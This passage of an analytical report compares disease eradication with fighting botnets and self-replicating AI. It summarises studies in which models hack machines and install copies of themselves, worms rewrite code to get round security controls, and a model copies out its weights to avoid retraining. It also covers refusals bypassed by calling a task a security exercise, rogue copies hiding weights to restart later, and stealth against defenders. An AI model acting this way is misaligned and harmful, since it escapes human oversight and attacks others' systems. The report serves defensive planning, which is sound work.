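The dividend also shrinks if it comes late. When Barrett was writing, the polio campaign expected to reach zero cases around 2005, and the world expected to save $1.5 billion a year once vaccination stopped. At a 3% discount rate, a benefit that arrives 23 years late is worth about half as much, and the campaign still costs money in the meantime. This doesn't mean the campaign should stop now. As Barrett points out, money already spent is irrelevant to that decision, which depends only on the remaining costs and the chance of finishing.

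Barrett and Hoel showed in *Optimal Disease Eradication* (2007) that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication. A permanently high rate is never best, because it costs nearly as much each year as eradication would, but continues indefinitely. Day and Read also favour the extremes for drug doses, though for a different reason.

Barrett also argues for acting early against a new disease, when a campaign would need to vaccinate fewer people. Eradication could be worth its cost then, even if it would not be once the disease is established. His example was SARS, the respiratory disease that had emerged shortly before he wrote.

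### The country that does least

A disease disappears from a country once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. This share is about 83% for polio, which has an R₀ of about six, and above 90% for measles. To eradicate the disease, every country has to reach this level, and a high average can't make up for one country that falls short. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If each of 50 countries had an independent 98% chance of eliminating a disease, all 50 would succeed only about 36% of the time.

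Barrett distinguishes cases by what each country gains from eliminating the disease. In some cases, every country gains regardless of what the others do. In others, a country gains only if all the others eliminate the disease too, so governments need assurance that the others will act. The hardest case is when the last country with the disease would lose by eliminating it, even though the world would gain. That country counts only its own benefit, which is smaller because its neighbours' success has already reduced its risk of infection. Assurance is not enough to change its decision, and the WHO has no power to punish it for refusing.

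Richer countries can pay the last country to finish, and they often have good reason to. Ending smallpox vaccination saved the United States about $150 million a year, worth about $5 billion in total at the same discount rate. The United States could have paid the whole international cost of the campaign and still saved far more than it spent. Yet in the programme's first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett suggests that governments hoped others would pay and that the benefits were spread too thinly for anyone to lobby hard for them. The polio campaign has the same difficulty. *World Polio Day* (Levin, October 2026) reported doctors' warnings about Britain's decision to end its direct funding.

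A weak link lowers the chance of success, and inadequate funding lowers it further, so a campaign that looks like a good investment for the world may still be a bad bet. From the start, the plan has to include the money to finish the campaign.

### Choosing without the numbers

Doctors rarely know how many resistant cells a tumour contains, how often new ones appear or how strongly the cells compete. Hansen and Read add that the link between progression and death is often unclear. Public health planners may overestimate the chance of success, since the last stages of eradication are usually harder than they expect, according to *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics*.

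The rule can still help when the inputs are rough. If plausible values put the threshold between 11% and 47%, a 5% chance of success is too low and a 60% chance is high enough. The choice depends on more precise inputs only when the chance of success is within that range.

When the chance of a cure is uncertain, it may be worth finding out more before choosing. Suppose the patient with ten years under containment has either a 5% or a 60% chance of a cure, and the two are equally likely. Attempting a cure immediately gives about 7.2 years on average, so containment is better. But if a test could show which chance was correct, the patient could attempt a cure only if it was 60%, and the average would rise to 11.2 years. Hansen and Read therefore suggest starting trials of containment in cancers with known markers of resistance. West and colleagues suggest a short first course of treatment to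 see how the tumour responds before committing to either strategy.

Officials may have to decide how much to pay for a better chance of eliminating a disease from a whole population. In *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*, Antillon, Huang and colleagues (2021) offer a method for calculating the extra cost of switching from the most cost-effective strategy to one more likely to achieve elimination, and apply it to sleeping sickness in three settings.

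The yearly risk of disaster under containment is especially hard to learn from experience. If it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, the average is still 2%, but the chance of lasting 35 years is about 61%, compared with 49% if the risk is known to be 2%. Ten years without a disaster would raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to about 60%.

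## Botnets, worms and AI that copies itself

Defenders have fought self-spreading software for decades and have nearly eliminated some of it. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A botnet is a group of infected machines that the same operators control and use to send spam, steal data or flood websites with traffic. Defenders can target the infected machines, the channel that carries commands to them, or the operators.

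### Conficker and Emotet

The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and infected several million of them. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, registered those addresses before the operators could use them. The operators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The group persuaded internet registries around the world to block the new addresses, and the operators eventually abandoned the botnet.

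The infections lasted much longer. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group had taken over the addresses. If the worm peaked at five to ten million machines, the number of infected machines halved only about every two years. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect.

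Conficker is a successful case of containment. The coalition limited the harm but did little to reduce the number of infected machines. Those machines did almost nothing without orders, so having a million of them was tolerable. But somebody had to keep control of the addresses they contacted for orders for as long as the machines remained infected, or the operators could have taken command again.

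The police operation against Emotet came closer to eradication. Emotet's operators infected computers and sold other criminals access to them. According to the US Department of Justice, they had infected about 1.6 million computers in the months before the operation. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers that ran the botnet and redirected the infected machines to police servers. That April, they used this connection to make Emotet remove itself from the machines.

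Emotet returned in November 2021, when TrickBot, a separate botnet that police had not eliminated, installed a new version of it on machines TrickBot already controlled. The new version encrypted its traffic differently. By March 2022, the security firm Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, less than a tenth of the earlier number.

In this report's terms, the police nearly emptied the treated population but left a reservoir: the source code, people who could use it, and TrickBot. Programmers created the new Emotet by deliberately changing the old one, which they could have done with no infected machines. It did not descend from infections that survived the police operation. The supply of new variants therefore depended very little on how many machines were infected, which weakens one of the main arguments for shrinking the population. This also means that Emotet's return is not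 an example of competitive release.

### Rivals for the same devices

Botnets that infect cheap connected devices are a better place to look for competitive release. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected about 600,000 home routers, cameras and video recorders at its peak, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis and colleagues, 2017). It shut down rival malware on each device and closed off ways for other malware to get in. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the device vulnerable, and it was often infected again within minutes.

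Such botnets can compete even more strongly than cells do. A sensitive cell only slows its resistant neighbour, whereas Mirai could exclude a rival from a device altogether. Hajime, a worm that appeared a few months after Mirai, seems to have excluded rivals deliberately. It infected the same kinds of device and blocked some of the routes Mirai used, and researchers never saw it attack anyone. Its author left a message on infected devices claiming to be securing them. Like the harmless competitor that Bhattacharya and colleagues tried against insect bacteria, Hajime held back a dangerous population by occupying its space, but Hajime's protection lasted only until the device restarted.

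If botnets compete this strongly, removing one should help the others. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a botnet of about 65,000 to 95,000 devices, and investigators took control of it. In October, the journalist Brian Krebs reported in *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs in Record DDoS* that rival botnets had divided up the freed devices. His sources, including an engineer at the network security firm Netscout, said a main beneficiary was Aisuru, by then the largest botnet of this type.

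The report is credible because the devices were still vulnerable and several botnets were searching for them, but it is weaker evidence that the takedown made Aisuru so large. Even if Aisuru had captured every Rapper Bot device, these would have made up less than a third of its roughly 300,000 devices. Aisuru had also grown quickly in April 2025, four months before the takedown, after its operators compromised a router maker's update server. A firm test would track individual devices from Rapper Bot to Aisuru and compare Aisuru's growth before and after the August takedown.

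Even then, the parallel with drug resistance would be loose. Aisuru survived because the police had acted against Rapper Bot instead, and its software was not necessarily harder to remove. The case suggests that taking down one botnet may do little to reduce the number of infected devices if nobody fixes them.

### Models that break in and install a copy

The machines Conficker infected fell idle without orders because the worm could not choose its next action. An AI model running on an infected machine might be able to. A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run it. Companies keep the weights of some models secret and let anyone download the weights of others, known as open-weight models. To replicate without help, a model must gain control of another computer, install its weights and supporting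 software there, and start a copy that can do the same.

In 2025, leading models could do many of these steps separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five models on the RepliBench tasks and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though all were improving quickly. By May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues had got models to complete the whole sequence, as they report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

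Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran its main experiment in two linked containers, which are isolated environments on one server that behave like separate computers. One held the AI model, and the other ran a website with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers told the model to break into the second container and install a working copy of itself there, then left it alone. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

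| Model | Runs | Refused | Installed a working copy | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
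| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Opus 4.6's 81% rate comes from only 36 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Opus had no access to its own weights, which Anthropic keeps secret, so it installed a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but at lower rates.

Most models had more trouble installing a working copy than breaking in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in but much better at installing the copy. Among the open-weight models, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs.

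Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for a second made from a successful first, and 6% for a third. If each copy had one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. This is a rough guide, because a real copy could try again and the targets differed at each step.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one instruction at the start and no human help after that. At the 33% rate in the table, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

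A population of copies can sustain itself only if each copy produces, on average, at least one working successor before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of p, producing one successor takes an average of 1/p attempts, which is about 17 at 6%, three at 33% and 1.2 at 81%. These figures assume that each target is known to be vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. If only one in 10,000 machines that a copy finds is suitable, a 33% success rate means about 30,000 attempts per successor.

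Suitable machines are probably much rarer on the internet than in the experiment. Each target had one easy flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The model already had the target's address. The target also needed expensive graphics processors (GPUs), which few internet-facing servers have, and about 119 gigabytes of free space for the largest model. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with GPUs is the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they did not test this.

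### A worm in a simulated company

The study that came closest to testing this search appeared in June. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm into a simulated company network at the University of Toronto. The network's 33 virtual machines imitated Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, and it started on a single machine with no knowledge of the network. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for a week each, without intervening.

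On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines. A chain of copies typically reached about five generations, so each generation took a little under a day and a half. Across all the runs, Guan and colleagues counted 954 attacks on individual machines:

| Stage | Attacks that reached it | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Found the machine's security flaw | 785 | 82% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 36% |
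| Started a working copy | 306 | 32% |

The paper reports that 44% of all attacks gained control, but that figure counts only the attacks that had already found the flaw. It also says the worm took control of 73.8% of the network on average, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. Neither error changes the overall result.

The worm spread widely, even though two in three attacks failed, because its copies repeated their attacks. If every attack had a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of five attacks on the same machine would succeed about 87% of the time. In practice, some machines were much harder to infect than others, and the spread slowed as only the harder ones remained.

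Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, and computers with the patch were protected from the worm. The Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. Three machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm used public security notices to take control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. A patch still closes the flaw it was written for, but a machine with another flaw remains at risk.

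Guan and colleagues made the worm's task easier. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran antivirus or other defensive software. The researchers also wrote tools for installing the copies. In earlier tests without these tools, the model often made errors. In the main runs, all copies drew their computing power from a shared pool that the researchers supplied, so those runs didn't test whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured GPU. In a separate test with real GPUs, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

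*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the study as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can hide. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm avoid detection. Ordinary measures such as patching, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still block its paths.

### Cheap devices without a datacentre

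Both of those worms needed GPUs, which are expensive and fairly rare. Anthropic's researchers asked whether a model could instead run on household gadgets, which are far more common and often poorly secured. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

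They tested separate parts of the problem. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman consider this an advantage over ordinary malware, which can't adapt itself to run on an unfamiliar device.

In another test, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across them, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

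The third test was whether an AI worm could copy itself across a network. The researchers planted the worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and instructed it to spread. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. None of the other open-weight models completed the process, although smaller ones managed individual steps.

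The experiment had two large simplifications. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the worm did not have to break in, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was also too big to run on the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The model that could run on cheap devices had not been shown to spread.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made a harsher version of this criticism. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread, and that they had left the machines open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In his view, the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate self-replication.

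Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model doing all of this on real devices. The test is still relevant even though the model was instructed to spread, because a criminal could give the same instruction. The missing login is a more serious weakness in the test, although many cheap devices have poor security. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the example of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes.

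The warning also depends on a forecast by Zhou and Freeman, who roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, a small model would only have passed the simplified test. Models small enough for one cheap device may have further to go. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a model with one billion parameters that controlled three devices in a home. It ran on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the television boxes has. The model followed its three rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

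Even a capable small model would have little computing power on a botnet. According to Stanciuc, a botnet as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Palisade's largest model needed two H100s, so by that measure the botnet's two million devices could run about 20 copies of it, though slow home connections would make it hard to pool their power.

### How fast the population would have to be cleaned

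Zhou and Freeman expect a population of copies on cheap devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, it would grow from one device to Kimwolf's two million in about 21 doublings, or two months. This assumes there are enough vulnerable devices.

With doubling time T, each copy founds new ones at a rate of ln 2/T a day. The population shrinks only if the average copy survives for less than

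T/ln 2

which is about 4.3 days for a doubling time of three days, and 7.2 days for one of five. Conficker's infections halved about every two years, so by the same formula the average one lasted nearly three years. If owners cleaned their gadgets at that rate, it would hardly slow an AI population at all. Professional defenders are faster, but Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder.

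The same calculation is worse for defenders on GPU servers, where each of Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes. At that pace, a shortage of suitable machines would probably limit the number of copies long before cleaning did. Defenders on either kind of hardware also have to prevent reinfection, as they do with Mirai, or a cleaned machine soon becomes a target again.

Unlike ordinary malware, a spreading model has to move very large files, which internet providers might notice. These transfers stand out less on GPU servers, because AI companies routinely move files of that size.

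### Variation, inheritance and competition among copies

A copied file of AI weights is normally identical to the original, so replication does not produce variants as cell division does in tumours and bacteria. But identical models can still behave differently. In Palisade's runs, copies chose various ways to transfer the weights and set up their software, and Air and colleagues expect this variation to make detection harder.

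In the Toronto study, some copies of the worm occasionally rewrote parts of their own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine. Guan and colleagues had not told the worm to improve its code. If a rewritten copy then replicated, it could pass the change on. Because the copies produced new versions themselves, rather than relying on programmers as Emotet did, the supply of new variants would rise with the size of the population, as it does in living things.

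Copies can also inherit what earlier copies have learned. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for their successors. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. Fleming's description of microbes as being educated by a low dose of penicillin fits this experiment quite well, though it was wrong about microbes. Copies that survive a failed attack could learn from it if they can record what happened.

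Copies of the same worm seem to compete less than botnets do. The Toronto copies reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and they shared stolen passwords and computing power. If defenders disabled a machine with a GPU, copies that depended on it could switch to another, and surviving copies could retake machines that defenders had cleaned. Removing some copies would therefore tend to hurt the rest by taking away their partners. However, the researchers designed the copies to cooperate. Worms with different makers might fight over devices, as Mirai and its rivals did.

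### The state of AI self-replication in December 2026

The studies cover most of the steps that a self-sustaining population would need, but none covers them all under realistic conditions.

| Step | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find targets | Given the address | Yes, in a network where every machine was vulnerable | Yes, in a network of eight machines |
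| Break in | Yes, through one easy flaw | Yes, in 36% of attacks | Not needed |
| Run the model on the captured machine | Yes | Yes, in a separate test | Set up a model, but another one on a server directed the worm |
| Make further copies | Yes, three in a row | Yes, up to seven generations | Yes, directed from the server |

No self-sustaining AI population is publicly known to exist outside a laboratory. Saxton quotes Anthropic's researchers, who wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because a small population on neglected devices could go unnoticed for some time.

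AI models have already broken into real systems. Common Dreams reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into two outside companies on its own. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. No model is known to have copied itself in either case.

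A model that can replicate will not necessarily try to. According to Air and colleagues, success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model attempted to replicate spontaneously. They also cite experiments in which models did try under particular circumstances. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of computers. In another, Claude 3 Opus took opportunities to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the figure was 0.5%.

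A person who wants an AI worm doesn't need a model inclined to copy itself. Open-weight models are free to download, and further training can remove their tendency to refuse. Some of the Qwen models in Palisade's study refused often, but the researchers could get around this by describing the task as a security exercise. At the time of the study, renting a GPU that could run Qwen3.6-27B cost one or two dollars an hour. The first AI population to spread outside a laboratory may therefore be one that somebody released on purpose.

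## Whether to contain or eradicate rogue AI

A rogue AI population is a set of AI copies that run and replicate without human authorisation or control. Researchers have proposed responses if one appears outside a laboratory, but they disagree about whether the aim should be to destroy it.

### Two published positions

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, makes the clearest argument for eradication. It divides the response to a catastrophic incident into two steps. Responders first cut the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. This step can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it can no longer act freely. Responders then eliminate the AI, and only afterwards restore what they shut down. If they restore the networks first, surviving copies can resume from roughly where they left off.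 Gruetzemacher calls the first step "containment", but he means a stage before eradication rather than a long-term alternative to it.

He gives an example of how survivors might wait. Before the shutdown, a capable system could split its weights into pieces and hide them on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggested that the emergency measures were ending, the program would restart the system. The system would run slowly, but it would have information about how its first attempt had failed.

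Gruetzemacher acknowledges that people could leave the shutdown in place indefinitely or replace all the affected hardware. He thinks this would be safest but doubts that anyone would do it unless the incident had come close to an existential disaster. Society could start to recover while the AI was only cut off, though with more difficulty.

His measures come in three classes. The mildest disrupts at most one data centre. The next restricts networks and whole groups of data centres, and the most severe shuts down power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably harm billions of people. He would use each class only when an incident threatened about as much damage as the measures would cause. For example, a worm that sent spam from television boxes would not justify shutting down a national network.

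Anthropic's advice is closer to containment. In their post, Zhou and Freeman recommend hardening computer systems so that self-copying AI can't easily spread, and preparing for a world where it is "here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). They expect a population of these AIs to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

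The two positions conflict less than they seem to, and each could be right about its own case. Gruetzemacher is writing about catastrophes, while Zhou and Freeman have in mind small models that spread slowly.

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites it for the scenario in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet.

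### What a worldwide attack could reach

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he considers them better whenever the targets are known.

| Option | What it could reach | Main obstacle | Cost |
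|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Electronics across about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion | Buildings shield the computers inside them | Power and communications fail, and other countries may retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| Internet shutdown | Much of the traffic between copies | Too many alternative routes, many outside US control | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
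| "Digital vermin" | Machines they can break into | The rogue AI may outcompete or delete them | They use up computing power and may be hard to remove |
| "Hunter/killer AI" | Machines it can break into | It has to be both powerful and controllable | It could itself escape human control |

Nuclear warheads exploding in space would produce the electromagnetic pulse, which would induce damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, so the servers in a data centre might survive while the power grid failed. People would then lack the equipment they needed to fight any rogue AI still running. Other nuclear powers would also have no easy way to tell the explosions from a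 first strike.

An internet shutdown could work in several ways. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, operate the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw their routes, but many of these companies are abroad. Cutting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would keep working.

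Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove the copies, and they would have to organise this without the internet.

Digital vermin, an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power on useless calculations. A hunter/killer AI would find the rogue copies and delete them. Its operators could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But an AI independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might be too independent for its operators to control.

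Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but also highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would save them for the second step, because they can't immediately cut off an AI's power or network access.

After the Toronto worm experiment, Jack Clark predicted in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the internet would come to resemble an ecology of attacking and defending agents, some of which find niches and live beyond human control. He suggested that people may need to release their own agents as "white blood cells", a less drastic defense than Vermeer's hunter/killer AI. Vermeer's AI is an emergency weapon with a task it can finish, whereas Clark's agents would patrol permanently, so his suggestion fits a world in which some rogue AI is always present.

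By the threshold rule, the pulse is a very poor gamble because it has little chance of destroying every copy, and a failed attempt would leave people much worse off. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, so countries should plan together beforehand and put most of their effort into prevention.

### Whether copies hold one another back

Neither Gruetzemacher nor Vermeer analyses a population of rogue AIs as a mixture of variants that differ in how well they survive attack. This section therefore relies on inference to apply the four questions from medicine and pest control to AI, and the numbers below are illustrative.

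A copy of a rogue AI is visible (the sensitive type) if defenders can find and remove it with their current methods, and stealthy (the resistant type) if they can't. Both types need computers to run on, and the number of vulnerable ones is limited, so visible copies could slow the spread of stealthy copies by occupying machines that the stealthy copies would otherwise have taken.

In the two-type tumour model, competition between the types slows growth substantially only when space is nearly full. If 10 million devices are vulnerable and visible copies occupy 500,000 of them, the visible copies slow the growth of stealthy copies by only 5%. To halve that growth, defenders would have to tolerate infections on five million devices. If there are few enough AI copies to tolerate, competition between them probably has little effect.

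The case for relying on competition is even weaker when rogue copies share methods of avoiding detection, because a visible copy that receives a stealthy copy's method becomes stealthy too. As with gene transfer between bacteria, visible copies then hold back stealthy ones only if crowding slows the spread of stealth more than sharing speeds it up.

Suppose visible copies occupy a tenth of the vulnerable devices, and a population with plenty of room doubles every three days. Crowding by the visible copies lowers the growth rate of stealthy copies by about 0.023 a day. If each stealthy copy converts one visible copy every 43 days by sharing its method of staying hidden, that cancels the effect. Even if visible copies occupied 90% of the devices, one conversion about every five days would be enough. Sending the method as a text file takes about a second, which is a tiny fraction of the time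 available in either case.

Copies with different goals may not share anything. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which researchers told several agents, none of which knew about the others, to convert the same system from Python into different programming languages. When the agents detected the conflicting changes, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours and used it against one another. They also disabled user accounts and stopped processes that other models were using.

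This is good evidence that AI agents can compete fiercely over one machine. But these agents competed because their tasks were incompatible, and worms descended from a single worm would probably have compatible tasks. The Toronto copies, which were designed to cooperate, are a closer model for that case. Competition is more likely between worms from different makers, as it was between Mirai and its rivals.

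Digital vermin are the nearest published counterpart to competitive suppression, but they would be outsiders rather than spared members of the rogue population. They resemble the harmless competitor that Bhattacharya and colleagues used against insect bacteria. An obvious weakness is that a program that can enter a vulnerable machine could close the security flaw instead of wasting the machine's computing power, which would keep rogue copies out and leave the owner with a working computer. Vermeer also notes that the plan depends on the rogue AI not having already closed the flaws on the machines it holds.

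### Takedowns, stealth and redesign

Takedowns would select for stealth even if the copies did not compete. Suppose that a worm has a million copies, 100 of them stealthy, and that without removals the number of each kind would double every three days. If defenders remove visible copies after an average of four days and stealthy ones after an average of 20, visible copies decline by about 2% a day, while stealthy copies grow by about 18%.

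| Day | Visible copies | Stealthy copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| 30 | 566,000 | 23,000 | 589,000 |
| 46 | 418,000 | 414,000 | 832,000 |
| 60 | 321,000 | 5,200,000 | 5,500,000 |

The campaign looks successful for about five weeks because the total number of copies falls. The people running it would benefit from tracking how long individual copies survive as well as how many there are.

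This example does not show that defenders should have left the visible copies alone. The stealthy copies grow at the same rate either way, because there are enough devices for both. The takedowns raise the stealthy share of the population but not the number of stealthy copies. Selection for stealth is not enough to justify containment in the manner of adaptive therapy, which also requires competitive release, meaning that removing the visible copies lets the stealthy ones grow faster.

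New variants may also arise differently from those in tumours. A cancer cell can't plan a way around a drug, but according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post about self-copying agents, selection would act on agents that are already trying to overcome obstacles. A single copy could try several methods in turn, keep one that works and record it for its successors. A "mutation" can be as simple as a line the model adds to its own instructions.

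The sum for resistant mutants still gives a rough idea of the danger if N is the number of copies and each has a fixed chance q per day of finding a way around the defences. While defenders shrink the population at rate d, the expected number of such discoveries is

qN/d

Suppose a rogue AI has 10,000 copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of making a useful discovery. If eradication shrinks the population by 10% a day, the expected number of discoveries is 0.1 in total. If containment holds the population at 10,000, the expected number is about 3.7 over a year. This favours eradication, especially as one discovery could soon spread to every copy.

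However, copies may look for a way around the defences mainly when something has gone wrong. Some copies of the Toronto worm rewrote their code after failed attacks. If being attacked makes copies a hundred times as likely to discover a way around the defences, the same cleanup would lead to about ten discoveries instead of 0.1. Containing the population with regular takedowns would also make copies search, for as long as the containment lasted.

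Fast removal is the best answer to this problem. If defenders shrink the population a hundred times as fast, so that almost every copy is gone within hours, the expected number of discoveries falls back to 0.1. The removal of Emotet through its own control channel came close to this. Slow, piecemeal takedowns seem to be the worst choice, because they put the survivors under pressure to change and give them time to do it.

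### Weights that anyone can download

Whether anyone can reach the last survivor of an AI worm depends on whether saved copies of its model's weights count as survivors. A worm can carry the weights with it or, as Zhou and Freeman point out, download them again from a public website. Removing the files from that site would not delete the copies that people have already saved. Published weights are therefore a permanent reservoir in practice, and defenders can at most eliminate, but not eradicate, a worm built on them.

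The remaining laboratory stocks of smallpox are no more dangerous than they were in 1980, but developers keep adding more capable models to the reservoir of published AI models. Somebody who releases a worm next year will probably have a better model to build it on than anyone has now.

Wiping out an outbreak is still worthwhile, even though the model's original release remains on a public website. The copies have also accumulated notes, stolen passwords and rewritten code, which exist only where the copies stored them. If defenders destroy all of that, the next outbreak has to start without it, unless a person has kept a backup, as Emotet's makers could have done.

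How often people release new worms also matters. If there are six releases a year and defenders take two months to eliminate each one, there will be an average of one live outbreak at any time. If they take a week, the world will be free of outbreaks about 89% of the time. Defenders would never eradicate worms permanently, but the level of outbreaks they have to tolerate could be close to zero. Countries that have eliminated measles deal with cases from abroad in the same way.

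### Hardening machines and sparing copies

"Containment" of a rogue AI could mean making machines harder to infect, as Anthropic advises, or deliberately leaving some copies alive to compete with worse ones, as doctors do with tumour cells in adaptive therapy. The first approach does not require leaving any rogue copies alive.

Hardening works like vaccination. If each copy would found R successors before somebody removed it, with every weak device open to attack, defenders have to fix at least 1 − 1/R of those devices to make the population shrink, which is the same formula as for a disease. The required share depends heavily on how quickly people clean infected machines. For a worm that would double every three days with no removals:

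| Average time before a device is cleaned | Successors per copy | Share of weak devices to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.3 | 57% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 86% |
| Nearly three years, as with Conficker | about 240 | 99.6% |

The calculation assumes that copies find devices at random and that a fixed device stays safe. The second assumption fails if an AI worm finds another flaw in a fixed device, so requiring a password or removing unneeded connections is better than patching one flaw. Hardening less than the required share of devices still slows the worm and limits its size, while hardening more makes it die out, so supporters of both containment and eradication have reason to harden devices.

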